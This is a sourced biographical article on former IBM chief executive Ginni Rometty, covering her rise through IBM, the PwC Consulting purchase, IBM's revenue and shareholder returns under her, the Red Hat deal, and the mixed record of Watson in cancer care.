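# Ginni Rometty: her career from engineering student to IBM chief executive, and after

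## How did an engineering graduate become IBM's chief executive?

Virginia "Ginni" Rometty (born 1957) is an American business executive who ran IBM, the computer and services company, from January 2012 to April 2020. She trained as an engineer, joined IBM in 1981 and rose through its consulting and services businesses. When she was appointed chief executive, Robertson (2011) reported for the Associated Press that she would be the first woman to lead the company in its hundred-year history. Since 2020 she has co-chaired OneTen (renamed SkillsRight in April 2026), an employer coalition that encourages companies to hire people for their skills, whether or not they have a degree.

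When Rometty joined IBM, it depended mainly on selling large computers to companies and governments. That business nearly failed in the early 1990s, which Hempel (2011) calls a "near death experience" in *IBM's new chief*. Lou Gerstner became chief executive in April 1993, kept the company together and turned it towards services. In the mid-1990s he combined its outsourcing, technology services and consulting groups into one division, IBM Global Services. The MIT case study *IBM*, by Woerner and Ross, describes this as a move from selling hardware and software to selling solutions and services. When the services organisation was young, its executives, including Sam Palmisano, had boasted that it would one day bring in half of IBM's revenue. Musich (2002) observed in *Big Blues Big Bet* that by early 2002, when Palmisano was about to succeed Gerstner, it was a $35 billion business and the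 boast looked realistic.

### Northwestern, General Motors and the first twenty years at IBM

Rometty grew up in a low-income family in a suburb of Chicago and entered Northwestern University in 1975. She could afford to apply to only two universities, she recalled in Northwestern Intersections' *A Fireside Chat with Ginni Rometty* (2023), and Northwestern offered financial aid and was close enough to reach by train. She wanted to be a doctor and planned to major in biomedical engineering. Organic chemistry went badly, and she took a course in human reproduction on a pass/fail basis to protect her grades. Mathematics suited her better because she could rebuild a result from its roots and had nothing to memorise. She graduated in 1979 with high honours in computer science and electrical engineering. (She traces her later work on hiring partly to her mother, who had only a high-school education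 when her husband left the family and who then studied a little at a time to get better jobs.)

General Motors gave Rometty a scholarship on condition that she worked for the company in the summers, according to Schoenberger's (2018) write-up of a talk she gave at Stanford. She worked on trucks and buses, and stayed for two years after graduating. Leahey (2012), in *Ginni Rometty*, says she started in 1979 at the General Motors Institute, which Leahey describes as a programme that let recent graduates try out various jobs at the car maker. On that description, the Institute was a way into General Motors and not a separate employer, so the two accounts are consistent. Rometty herself named General Motors in an interview for PBS's *Ginni Rometty*.

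IBM hired her in 1981 as a systems engineer, a technical employee who helped customers install and use its computers. She began in the Detroit office, according to *Palmisano Hands The IBM Reins To Rometty* (Morgan, 2011). She soon moved into management, with clients in banking, insurance, telecommunications, manufacturing and health care. In 1991 she joined the IBM Consulting Group, a forerunner of today's IBM Consulting. IBM's announcement of her appointment as chief executive also lists, without dates, her posts as general manager of the insurance and financial services sector worldwide and of Global Services for the Americas. She held the Global Services post in July 2002, when IBM bought PwC Consulting.

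### Why the price of PwC Consulting fell

PwC Consulting, the consulting arm of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, had about 30,000 employees. In 2000 Hewlett-Packard negotiated to buy it for close to $18 billion but withdrew, citing "unfriendly market conditions", according to Accounting Today's *It's 'blue' skies for PwC Consulting*. IBM also bid that year, but it "could not justify the margin at that time", its finance chief, John Joyce, told analysts in 2002, according to CRN's *IBM Buys PwC Consulting For $3.5 Billion*. On 30 July 2002 IBM agreed to buy the business for $3.5 billion. Greg Brenneman, who ran PwC Consulting, said the talks had started only about ten days earlier.

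The slump in technology spending explains part of the fall. Christine Ferrusi Ross, an analyst at Forrester Research, told CRN that the markets for consulting and systems integration had "dried up", and share prices had dropped as well. The rest has to do with accounting, because an auditor must be independent of the companies whose books it checks, and PricewaterhouseCoopers was selling consulting to companies that it also audited. InternetNews' *IBM-PwC Deal Gets OK* (2002) explained that this became hard to defend after the corporate accounting scandals of the time, and the firm decided to separate the two businesses. It had planned to float the consulting arm on the stock market and had spent millions of dollars advertising a new name for it, Monday. IBM was therefore buying from an owner that had already promised to leave the business, in a year when a flotation looked unattractive.

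The independence rules had also held the consultants back, so IBM stood to gain by freeing them from those rules. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited IBM, so neither could subcontract work to the other. eWeek reported that Joyce told analysts he expected sales to the firm's audit clients to improve at once, but also expected to lose clients who competed with IBM. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2002), agreed not to challenge the accounting firm's independence if the two companies met certain conditions. PricewaterhouseCoopers could not keep any IBM shares, share revenue with IBM or market jointly with it. IBM could not use the PwC name, and for three years it had to use a different auditor for the units containing the acquired business.

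Consulting magazine printed a comparison with two earlier purchases beside a 2002 interview with Rometty:

| Buyer and business | Year | Price | Annual revenue | Price divided by revenue | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDS, A.T. Kearney | 1995 | $628 million | $346 million | 1.82 | 1,007 |
| Cap Gemini, Ernst & Young's consultants | 2000 | $11.1 billion | $4.05 billion | 2.74 | 17,348 |
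| IBM, PwC Consulting | 2002 | $3.5 billion | $5.55 billion | 0.63 | 30,000 |

The last ratio depends on the revenue figure used. IBM (2002) and PricewaterhouseCoopers put the unit's revenue at about $4.9 billion, excluding expenses that clients reimburse, which raises the ratio to 0.71. The price also rose, to $3.9 billion in July 2003, partly after a review of the assets transferred. Even with the higher price and the lower revenue, IBM paid 80 cents per dollar of revenue, less than a third of Cap Gemini's rate. IBM's 2011 announcement called the purchase the largest acquisition in the history of professional services. The table shows that it was larger than Cap Gemini's by headcount, but that Cap Gemini had paid about three times as much.

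### Joining the two firms

Rometty was 45 when IBM chose her to run the combined business. On the day of the announcement, between television interviews in New York, she called several of her big customers to say that she would stay involved in their accounts, according to Time's *Ginni Rometty*. IBM was paying for people, whom she described in 2023 as "humans, not parts", and they could resign. This was an unusual problem for a computer company.

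The planners began by examining more than 100 differences in how the two firms operated, Eric Pelander later told Consulting magazine. He belonged to the small senior team that evaluated and carried out the purchase. The team kept PwC's practice in many areas, such as the promotion of partners, but used IBM's rules for internal finance, such as tracking prospective sales. By contrast, IBM had simply absorbed Mainspring, the 250-person firm with which Pelander came to the company in 2001.

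IBM announced from the start that it would use PwC's operating model. Rometty explained in 2002 that each consultant would belong to both an industry, such as banking, and a solution area, a type of work that cuts across industries. IBM's own consultants had belonged to only one or the other. The new model drew on both companies, although Rometty called it PwC's. *IBM Completes PwC Acquisition* (Olavsrud, 2002) reported that IBM supplied the division into industries and PwC the list of solution areas. When the sale closed on 2 October 2002, the heads of the Americas, of Europe with the Middle East and Africa, and of Asia Pacific all came from PwC and reported to Rometty. She said that IBM did this deliberately, to retain staff who wanted to see someone they knew in charge.

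IBM also paid PwC's consultants to stay. Separately from the purchase price, it set up four to five years of retention payments for the partners, the senior consultants who had shared in the firm's profits. Partners signed agreements not to compete, and other staff had a separate retention scheme. IBM also adopted PwC's career framework, which graded consultants on industry knowledge, technical and financial skill, business sense and mentoring, and kept its own executive training.

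Pelander's team debated whether to go slowly and get the design right or go fast and accept some breakage, and chose speed. The two businesses ran side by side for the last quarter of 2002 while the team worked out the details. Rometty's date for combining them into a single organisation was 1 January 2003. She believed that earlier purchases of consulting firms had suffered because the buyers moved slowly and lacked what she called a "cradle", an existing services division with links between its parts. She credited Gerstner for the fact that IBM had one.

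Some people doubted that consultants belonged inside a manufacturer. A Gartner analyst quoted in eWeek's *IBMs PwC Deal Rocks Services Landscape* warned PwC's clients that they would start to hear the consultants pushing IBM products, and at least one Global Services customer complained to eWeek that the division's staff always proposed IBM servers. When Consulting magazine raised the issue of independence, Rometty replied that hardly any consulting firm was independent by then, since so many took marketing fees from suppliers or sat on one another's boards. She said clients wanted objective advice and someone to stand behind it. Her point about competitors was fair, but her reply did not explain how a client could tell whether IBM's advice was objective.

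In the same interview she said that IBM had secured 99 percent of the partners. A year later, in the 2003 news report *Consulting unit helps Big Blue grow*, she put retention at more than 98 percent of roughly 1,100 partners. Both figures are IBM's own, and it is unclear which partners they cover, since Consulting magazine had counted 2,600 at the time of the sale. Partners also had good reasons to stay regardless of how the merger was going, including payments still to come, non-compete agreements and a poor market for consultants. Still, former PwC partners who had no reason to flatter IBM told Consulting magazine's *The Soul of a New Consultancy* (2004) that the company had done a good job of keeping people at their level, though it had done less well with those below them. The common complaints were bureaucracy and a growing shortage of mentors, even though Rometty had said IBM would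 adopt mentoring from PwC. IBM would not disclose how many of the acquired consultants remained.

Partners in a partnership take home the firm's profits, whereas a corporation has to keep some for its shareholders. Pelander told Consulting magazine that junior partners took pay cuts of about 10 percent and the most senior as much as 30 percent. In exchange they received IBM shares and options, with a promise that some of them would get a second round a year later. When the year was up, he said, everyone thought they were above average. Within PwC, the consultants from Price Waterhouse and those from Coopers & Lybrand had also not fully merged before IBM bought them.

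The purchase hurt IBM's existing consultants too. In September 2002 InternetNews, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that IBM planned to cut 4,000 jobs from its consulting operations, about 5 percent of the combined workforce. A year later, Katrina Menzigian of the research firm IDC called the purchase a smart move but said that clients still sensed tension between the two groups. She also questioned keeping all the consultants in one division, because they would integrate more slowly with the rest of IBM.

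### Results, and whose deal it was

In the fourth quarter of 2002, the first that included PwC Consulting, Global Services revenue rose 17 percent, or around $1.5 billion, to $10.6 billion. Most of that rise was revenue IBM had bought, since PwC Consulting had been bringing in about $1.2 billion a quarter in revenue before the sale. eWeek's *IBM Exceeds Earnings Expectations* (2003) reported that acquisition-related charges of $614 million helped pull IBM's net earnings for the quarter down by 56 percent.

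Later years are a better test, though an imperfect one. In 2004 Global Services revenue grew 8 percent to $46.2 billion. In IBM's annual report for that year, Palmisano attributed the growth mainly to outsourcing. He also listed Rometty's unit as a contributor but gave no figure for it. New contracts signed by Global Services fell that year from $55 billion to $43 billion. In 2005 revenue grew only 2 percent, to $47.4 billion. Palmisano explained in IBM's *2005 Annual Report* that customers were moving to smaller and shorter deals, which had forced IBM to change how it sold services and what it spent on delivering them. But IBM's revenue from redesigning and running clients' business processes, work close to Rometty's that several divisions shared, rose 28 percent to $4 billion.

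The purchase looks sound in the longer run. By 2009 IBM was about 50 percent larger than its nearest rival in technology consulting and integration, according to Consulting magazine's *IBM's Emergence as the Profession's Largest Firm* (2009). The PwC consultants, whom IBM had acquired cheaply, were a large part of that lead, though acquisitions were not the only reason for it, as an IBM executive told the magazine.

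Rometty deserves more credit for making the PwC deal work than for the deal itself. Palmisano credited her with both in *I.B.M. Names Virginia Rometty as New Chief Executive* (Lohr, 2011): "She did the deal, and she made it work." But IBM had already tried to buy the business in 2000, under Gerstner, and in July 2002 Rometty ran one region of Global Services. She reported to Doug Elix, who headed the division; Elix and Joyce spoke for the deal on the call with analysts, and Palmisano was chief executive. *IBM Appoints Successor to CEO Samuel Palmisano* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2011) credited Palmisano himself with engineering the purchase. Lohr's statement that Rometty "championed" it is easier to accept, since an executive can argue hard for a purchase that her superiors then make. She ran the merged unit from its first day and was still running it in 2005. Pelander credited "a number of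 senior leaders" with respecting PwC's culture, but the integration was Rometty's job, and she would have taken the blame if the partners had walked out.

### Promotion and succession

In 2005 Palmisano split Global Services, which then brought in about half of IBM's revenue, among three executives who reported directly to him. Rometty took consulting and related services under the name Enterprise Business Services, Mike Daniels took technology services, and Bob Moffat took operations. The change made Rometty a senior vice president and removed the layer of management between her and Palmisano. An analyst quoted in NBC News' *IBM reorganizes $50-billion-a-year unit* saw the split as a way to give the next generation more responsibility. Linda Cohen of Gartner, quoted in *IBM Divides to Conquer* (Gibson, 2006), thought it was a difficult way to run a company and expected a single leader to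 emerge.

Rometty moved from services to sales before taking on marketing and strategy as well. Morgan dates the first change to July 2009 and the second to a year later. Lohr dates her final post before chief executive, senior vice president for sales, marketing and strategy, to 2009, but eWeek's *IBM Reorg Consolidates Power at the Top* describes a memo of 19 July 2010 in which Palmisano added marketing and strategy to the sales organisation she already led. In that post she was responsible for IBM's worldwide results, including more than $99 billion of revenue in 2010, and led its push into China, India, Brazil and dozens of smaller markets. These markets brought in 23 percent of revenue in 2011, and IBM wanted 30 percent by 2015. She also pressed to expand the data analysis business, which Palmisano said she had identified as a growth area while still in consulting.

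The 2010 reshuffle left three plausible successors. Rometty ran sales, Daniels now ran all of services, and Steve Mills ran both software and hardware. Age mattered because IBM chief executives customarily retired at 60 and Mills was already 58. Analysts quoted in *I.B.M. Moves to Concentrate Power at Top* (2010) thought Daniels and Rometty were the most likely candidates. However, industry analyst Rob Enderle said in Channel Insider's *IBM's Rometty to Take Big Blue Into Next 100 Years* that many observers had expected Mills to get the job, but that Rometty was the better choice because she had moved around the company more.

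IBM announced its decision on 25 October 2011. Mills had just turned 60, Daniels was 56 and Rometty was 54, so under the custom she could expect about six years in the post and Daniels about four. "Ginni got it because she deserved it," Palmisano told Lohr, and he denied that her sex played any part. In IBM's announcement he cited the PwC integration, her work in emerging markets and her part in turning Watson, the quiz-playing computer system, into a commercial product. He did not compare her with the other candidates. The analysts' view that age influenced the choice is an inference, though a reasonable one. Rometty took over on 1 January 2012. Palmisano stayed on as chairman, and she inherited the 2015 earnings target IBM had set under him.

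## What did she change at IBM, and how did the company do?

Rometty took over just after a record year for IBM. Revenue had risen 7 percent in 2011 to $107 billion, and operating earnings per share had risen 15 percent to $13.44, according to IBM's *2011 Annual Report*. (Operating earnings are IBM's own measure of profit, which leaves out certain acquisition and pension costs.) The investor Warren Buffett, who had previously avoided technology companies, had recently disclosed a 5.5 percent stake that cost him more than $10 billion, according to Crossing Wall Street's *BusinessWeek on IBM*.

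But IBM's customers were starting to buy computing differently. For decades they had bought IBM's machines and software and paid its staff to keep them running. Now they could rent computing power from Amazon over the internet, an arrangement called cloud computing, and those who did needed less equipment and less help. IBM could sell cloud services too, but Kelleher (2014) warned in *IBM's double dilemma* that these cheaper services might take business from its core products.

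### The 2015 Roadmap

IBM had also promised investors at least $20 of operating earnings per share in 2015. Palmisano made the pledge in 2010, according to International Business Times. IBM had met its earlier target, $10 a share by 2010, a year early.

Earnings per share are profit divided by the number of shares, so a company can raise the figure by earning more or by buying back shares. Under its 2015 Roadmap, IBM planned to do both by adding about $20 billion of revenue in growing businesses, saving $8 billion through higher productivity and spending $50 billion on buybacks.

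Buffett calculated the effect of the buybacks in a letter quoted in The New York Times' *The Truth Hidden by IBM's Buybacks* (2014). If the share price averaged $200, he wrote, IBM could buy 250 million shares for $50 billion, leaving 910 million. At $300 it could buy 167 million, so he hoped the price would stay low. His figures imply that IBM started with about 1.16 billion shares. Without buybacks, it would have needed about $23 billion of operating earnings to reach $20 a share, about 40 percent more than it earned in 2011, compared with about $18 billion, or 12 percent more, if it had 910 million shares.

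The buybacks worked as Buffett described, but profit barely grew. IBM's operating earnings were $16.6 billion in 2011 and $16.7 billion in 2014, while operating earnings per share rose 21 percent, from $13.65 to $16.53. Almost all of that rise came from the smaller number of shares. These figures leave out the chip business, which IBM was selling by then.

The New York Times column argued that IBM had spent its money on the wrong things. Since 2000, IBM had spent $108 billion on buying back its own shares, $59 billion on capital spending and $32 billion on acquisitions. The comparison leaves out research and development, which had cost IBM nearly $70 billion by the end of 2011. Buybacks were still the largest of these expenses, and IBM borrowed to help pay for them.

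Rometty gave up the target on 20 October 2014, after third-quarter revenue had fallen 4 percent and operating earnings per share 10 percent. Martin Schroeter, the finance chief, said IBM no longer expected to reach $20 a share in 2015, according to Channel Futures' *Rometty's Three-Point Plan to Save IBM*. The shares fell more than 7 percent that day. "We are disappointed in our performance," Rometty said in a company statement reprinted in HPCwire's *IBM Reports 2014 Third-Quarter Results* (2014). She pointed to a sudden slowdown in customers' buying in September and to the pace of change in the industry. An analyst at Janney Capital Markets told the Associated Press (2014) that dropping the target might free IBM to concentrate on growth. Operating earnings for 2015 were $14.92 a share.

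Palmisano had set the target, and Rometty kept it for almost three years while revenue fell. In her first letter to shareholders, in the 2011 report, she wrote that IBM was "well on track" to meet it.

### Businesses sold and bought

Hardware was IBM's weakest area, with revenue down 18 percent in 2013. In January 2014 IBM agreed to sell its low-end server business to the Chinese company Lenovo for $2.3 billion, well below the $4 billion price reported the previous spring. In October it announced that it would pay the chip maker GlobalFoundries about $1.5 billion over three years to take over IBM's chip manufacturing, which was losing about $100 million a quarter. IBM kept its chip research. The deal brought a pre-tax charge of $4.7 billion, which reduced IBM's net income for the quarter to $18 million. Schroeter told analysts that such sales would lower revenue in the near term but improve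 profit margins and free up money for newer businesses. By the end of 2019, IBM under Rometty had sold businesses with more than $10 billion of annual revenue.

Her first large purchase was SoftLayer, a company that rented out computing power, for $2 billion in June 2013. IBM needed it because its own cloud service had just lost a prominent contest to build a private cloud for the CIA. Amazon won, and IBM protested, partly because its own bid was $54 million lower. The protest drew attention to the CIA's "grave" doubts that IBM's technology could cope with surges in use, according to a *Businessweek* article excerpted by Longreads, and a federal judge ruled that IBM had "lacked any chance of winning". In *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty gets past the Big Blues* (Lev-Ram, 2014), SoftLayer's chief executive, Lance Crosby, conceded that Amazon "simply had a better product at that time". Rometty called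 the contest "a learning experience". IBM then committed $1.2 billion to cloud data centres.

Red Hat was a much larger purchase, at about $34 billion. IBM announced the deal in October 2018 and completed it on 9 July 2019. Red Hat's best-known product is a version of Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read, use and change. Since the code is free, Red Hat charges companies a subscription for tested versions, security updates and support. It also sells OpenShift, software for running applications in the same way on a company's own machines and on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or others.

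OpenShift was a large part of what IBM wanted. Many of IBM's customers had invested heavily in their own data centres and were unlikely to move everything to a rented cloud. They would need a mixture of the two, which the industry calls hybrid cloud, and software to connect the parts. In IBM's *2019 Annual Report*, Rometty put the market for this at $1.2 trillion and stressed that Red Hat's software worked with any supplier's cloud. IBM could therefore earn money from customers who rented computers from Amazon, which suited IBM because it had fallen behind in renting out its own.

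IBM paid about ten times Red Hat's annual revenue of $3.4 billion. It had paid less than one year's revenue for PwC Consulting. Software subscriptions renew and cost little to extend to another customer, so they are worth more relative to revenue than consulting, but IBM needed Red Hat to grow for many years to justify the price. IBM's total debt rose from $45.8 billion to $62.9 billion during 2019.

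### The strategic imperatives

Rometty asked investors to judge her by the businesses IBM called its strategic imperatives: data analysis, cloud, mobile, social and security. *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty on leadership, challenges, and reinvention* (Lev-Ram, 2014) quotes her as saying, "Growth is always a question of remixing." In its report for 2015, IBM (2016) put revenue from the strategic imperatives at $29 billion, or 35 percent of the company's total, up from 22 percent two years earlier.

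Those percentages make the change look larger than it was, because total revenue was shrinking. They imply that the strategic imperatives added about $7 billion of revenue in two years while the rest of IBM lost about $24 billion, partly because IBM sold businesses and the dollar strengthened. Revenue from the strategic imperatives grew another 11 percent in the last quarter of 2016, to $9.5 billion (Fortune, 2017), but IBM's total revenue fell again. According to Vanian (2017), in *IBM Still Hopeful After 19 Consecutive Quarters Of Declining Revenue*, analysts pressed Schroeter to say when the growth would outweigh the decline, but IBM would not give a date.

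IBM itself decided what belonged in the group, and sceptics wondered how much of the growth was new business and how much was existing work under a new label. The categories also overlapped, as IBM acknowledged, because it counted some products in more than one. As a result, data analysis and cloud alone added up to $28 billion in 2015, close to the $29 billion total for the whole group, which also included mobile, social and security.

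Cloud was the most doubtful category. Rometty wrote that revenue of $10 billion made IBM's cloud business the largest in the world, but only $4.5 billion of that came from services delivered over the internet, the part comparable to Amazon's. IBM's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) also counts hardware, software and consulting for clients' own clouds as cloud revenue, and describes this definition as consistent with earlier practice. These were real sales, but some were of products and services close to what IBM had always sold.

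### Revenue, profit and shareholder returns

The table draws on IBM's annual reports for 2015 and 2019. Revenue for 2011 to 2013 leaves out the chip business, so the 2011 figure is lower than the one IBM first published. The last two columns show what $100 invested at the end of 2011 would have become with dividends reinvested, calculated from the returns in the two reports.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Net income ($ billion) | $100 in IBM shares | $100 in the S&P 500 |
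|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 105.1 | 15.9 | $100 | $100 |
| 2012 | 102.9 | 16.6 | $106 | $116 |
| 2013 | 98.4 | 16.5 | $106 | $154 |
| 2014 | 92.8 | 12.0 | $93 | $175 |
| 2015 | 81.7 | 13.2 | $82 | $177 |
| 2016 | 79.9 | 11.9 | $103 | $198 |
| 2017 | 79.1 | 5.8 | $99 | $241 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 8.7 | $76 | $231 |
| 2019 | 77.1 | 9.4 | $94 | $304 |

Two of the low profits had special causes, the chip deal in 2014 and a $5.5 billion charge in 2017 for a change in US tax law. The returns to shareholders are harder to excuse. Someone who bought IBM shares when Rometty took over and reinvested every dividend had lost 6 percent by the end of 2019. The same investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have tripled, and $100 invested in the index's technology companies would have become about $444.

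IBM's revenue fell for 22 quarters in a row during Rometty's tenure, though some accounts say 24. Revenue last grew in the first quarter of 2012 and did not grow again until the fourth quarter of 2017, according to Fox Business' *IBM's Reports Revenue Growth After 22 Consecutive Declines*. Vanian's (2018) *IBM Ends 22 Straight Quarters of Declining Revenue* first gave the figure as 23 and was later corrected. The recovery owed much to a new mainframe, a type of large computer whose sales jump when a new model appears. In the fourth quarter of 2017, mainframe sales rose more than 70 percent while revenue from technology services fell 4 percent, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported. By the fourth quarter of 2018, IBM's revenue was falling again.

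IBM reported revenue of $77.1 billion for 2019, 28 percent less than it first reported for 2011. The common claim that revenue had fallen more than 40 percent by then, to below $60 billion, appears to rely on later accounts. In November 2021, under Rometty's successor, IBM turned the unit that ran clients' computer systems into a separate company, Kyndryl, and removed the unit's revenue from its figures for earlier years. The decline looks larger than it was if the 2011 figure includes that business and the 2019 figure doesn't.

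IBM's revenue shrank by 4.0 percent a year from 2011 to 2019, but in its 2019 report the company attributed only 0.5 points of that to performance. It attributed 2.2 points to currency and 1.3 to selling businesses. IBM earned more than 60 percent of its revenue outside the United States, and a stronger dollar reduces the value of foreign sales. In 2015, for example, revenue fell 12 percent as reported but only 1 percent by IBM's adjusted measure.

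By this count, IBM's remaining businesses lost about 4 percent of their revenue in eight years, so Rometty could fairly describe them as "approximately flat". But the breakdown has no separate line for acquisitions, so revenue from the companies IBM bought, including Red Hat, seems to count as performance. Without it, the older businesses would look worse. Flat revenue was also a poor result in an industry that was growing fast.

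### Her defence and her critics

Rometty made the case for her tenure in her last letter as chief executive, in IBM's 2019 report. She wrote that since 2012 IBM had bought 65 companies, invested more than $120 billion and returned $97 billion to shareholders. She also wrote that it had "reinvented 50 percent" of its portfolio (IBM's official biography of her says more than 50 percent), and that cloud had grown from 4 percent of revenue in 2013 to 27 percent, or $21.2 billion. The acquisitions and the investment are matters of record. The 50 percent is difficult to check because she does not explain what counts as reinvented, and the cloud figure uses IBM's broad definition of cloud.

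The criticism that Rometty was late to move into cloud computing is largely right, though she shares the blame. Lev-Ram (2014), in *Ginni Rometty's terrible, horrible (no good, very bad) day*, thought that she and her executives should have moved faster, but doubted that anyone else would have done better. IBM bought SoftLayer about a year and a half into her tenure, when Amazon was already well ahead. Much of the delay came before she became chief executive in 2012, but she had been in charge of strategy since 2010. When Lev-Ram asked whether IBM could have moved faster before then, Rometty did not blame Palmisano, saying, "Look, I was part of this company then."

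Her critics also objected to the layoffs. In early 2014 IBM was cutting as many as 13,000 of its 431,000 jobs under a $1 billion restructuring plan, which Kelleher linked directly to the $20 target. The union federation IndustriALL's *IBM CEO abandons Roadmap 2015* (2014) blamed the Roadmap for tens of thousands of dismissals worldwide and for cuts in pay and benefits. IndustriALL was campaigning against IBM at the time, and its suggestion that the campaign made Rometty drop the target is poorly supported, given the results IBM announced that day. Its complaint that employees bore much of the burden of meeting the target is more persuasive, since cost cutting was part of the plan. Employees also criticised Rometty for accepting bonuses while IBM laid people off and moved work abroad.

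In August 2020 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, found reasonable cause to believe that IBM had discriminated against older employees in its layoffs between 2013 and 2018, when Rometty was chief executive. It concluded that IBM's highest ranks had given instructions to reduce the number of older workers to make room for people early in their careers. The finding was not a court judgment, and IBM denied any systematic age discrimination, saying that it based its decisions on the skills it needed.

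### Krishna, and what became of Red Hat

On 30 January 2020 IBM announced that Arvind Krishna, who ran its cloud and AI software business, would succeed Rometty. He took over on 6 April, according to the 2019 annual report, although some biographies give 1 April. Jim Whitehurst, the head of Red Hat, became IBM's president. Rometty stayed on as executive chairman until 31 December 2020. She retired at 63, three years past the customary age for IBM's chief executives. Earnings per share from continuing operations fell from $10.57 in 2019 to $6.13 in 2020, partly because of a $2.04 billion restructuring charge, according to AIwire's *IBM Reports 2020 Fourth-Quarter and Full-Year Results* (2021).

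Krishna had played a central part in the Red Hat purchase, and he built his strategy around it. By the end of 2021 IBM had $21 billion less debt than at the time of the purchase. In 2025 revenue rose 6 percent, adjusted for currency, to $67.5 billion. Free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) reached $14.7 billion, the most in over a decade. Software grew 9 percent and brought in about 45 percent of revenue, according to IBM's *2025 Annual Report*. In the report, Krishna named hybrid cloud and AI as the two foundations of the company's strategy.

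In July 2026 Krishna warned investors that second-quarter results would disappoint, and the shares fell more than 25 percent, one of the largest drops in IBM's history. He said that customers had put off infrastructure projects to buy data-centre components before prices rose, and that reports about the security capabilities of a new Anthropic model had distracted them. Millward (2026) reported in *IBM CEO's Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle* that the shares had recovered part of the loss by 11 August.

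Neither of Krishna's explanations concerned Red Hat, which by then had revenue of about $8 billion a year. That revenue had more than doubled since the purchase, growing by about 12 percent a year, while IBM's had barely grown for most of Rometty's tenure, even by the company's own adjusted measure. Whether $34 billion was a good price also depends on Red Hat's profits and on how much business it brings to the rest of IBM. But the purchase gave IBM a growing business at the centre of its strategy, which SoftLayer had not done. Rometty and Krishna share the credit, because she approved the deal as chief executive and he has run the combined company for most of the time since.

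## What did she do and say about artificial intelligence?

Rometty's work on artificial intelligence began with Watson, the IBM computer system that beat two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. She helped turn it into something IBM could sell, and as chief executive she put it at the centre of IBM's marketing. Her views on how companies and governments should handle AI grew partly out of her work on Watson, particularly in hospitals.

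### From quiz show to brand

David Ferrucci, an IBM scientist, proposed the Watson project in 2006, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). He wanted to advance natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. On Jeopardy! the host reads a clue and contestants reply with the question it answers. The clues can be about anything and often rely on puns, so IBM could not write a rule for each one. Watson, which was not connected to the internet, searched a large store of text for many possible answers. It then scored each answer against the evidence and buzzed in only when its confidence was high enough.

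In *A conversation with Ginni Rometty* (2017), an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Rometty explained why it mattered that a computer could play a quiz. IBM had already built a computer that beat the world chess champion, but a fast enough machine can play chess by calculation. In a quiz, the machine has to work out from context what a word means, such as whether "chick" is a young woman or a young chicken.

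Schoenberger credits Rometty with leading the team that prepared Watson for commercial use. That fits her job in 2011, when she ran sales, marketing and strategy. Ferrucci's researchers had built the system, and her task was to find out who would pay for it.

By 2017 IBM was selling a wide range of products under the name Watson, though they had less technology in common than the shared name suggested. Rometty called Watson "the AI platform for business" and said outside developers could build whatever they liked on it. One tool estimated a person's character from about 250 words of their writing. Another assessed the tone of a message, and she said some of her staff ran their notes through it before sending them to her. Retailers used Watson to guide shoppers round a store, insurers used it to answer questions online, and a record producer used it to study five years of public mood before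 writing a song.

She also said that Watson would "touch a billion people" that year. She was counting the customers of IBM's customers, many of whom would not have known they were using it. When journalists pressed her about Watson in February 2019, she said that people kept asking about the size of the business, but "I call it a capability" (Lashinsky, 2019, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*). That was a reasonable description of software that IBM built into other products, but it left outsiders with no sales figure by which to judge Watson after years of advertising.

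### Watson for Oncology

Rometty argued that medical research appears faster than any doctor can read it (she put it at 8,000 papers a day), so a system that could read all of it would help doctors choose treatments. Within about a year of the quiz, IBM was working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, as InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* reported. The product that followed, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for individual patients.

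At Davos, Rometty described how IBM trained its medical AI system. Engineers loaded textbooks, journals and about 18 million papers, and taught the system medical vocabulary. Specialists then spent tens of thousands of hours asking it questions and correcting its answers. Next, the trainers added records of patients whose outcomes were already known, so that they could check each recommendation against what had happened. Doctors could add limits, such as a patient's wish to still have children. Because doctors did not want "a black box", the system gave its confidence as a percentage and listed its main sources.

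Rometty said that Watson had started with breast, lung and colon cancer, and that by the end of 2017 it would have trained on the cancers that make up 80 percent of the world's cases. Her wording was loose, and Kuo (2017), writing for the World Economic Forum, reported the much larger claim that Watson would have worked out what causes them. She also said hospitals in countries including India, China, Thailand, Finland and Italy were adopting the system.

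She did not mention the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which had already put its own Watson project on hold. MD Anderson and IBM had started work in 2012 on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was separate from the system at Memorial Sloan Kettering. It was supposed to read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients so that doctors could "offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", in the words of an audit quoted in ITPro's *Big Data news* (2017).

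The University of Texas, which owns MD Anderson, published that audit on 31 January 2017, less than two weeks after Rometty's interview. It put the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. About $39 million of that went to IBM. MD Anderson never used the system to treat patients. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that nobody had updated the system to work with the hospital's new patient records, so it could not read current data.

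The audit examined purchasing and did not judge the quality of the software, though it is often cited as proof that Watson failed. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported its finding that MD Anderson had skirted the university's procurement rules. IBM maintained that the research had succeeded and that the hospital could have used the system. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, a university spokeswoman said that former partners could bid for the follow-up work. The hospital clearly shares the blame, but after five years and $62 million, the project had not produced a tool that doctors could use.

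STAT, a health news site, published stronger evidence about the software in September 2017, less than four months before Rometty's deadline for the 80 percent. Its reporters looked at Watson for Oncology in hospitals from South Korea to Slovakia to Florida. According to the version KQED published, only a few dozen hospitals had adopted the software three years after IBM began selling it, and it still had difficulty learning about different forms of cancer. Doctors outside the United States complained that its advice favoured American patients and methods.

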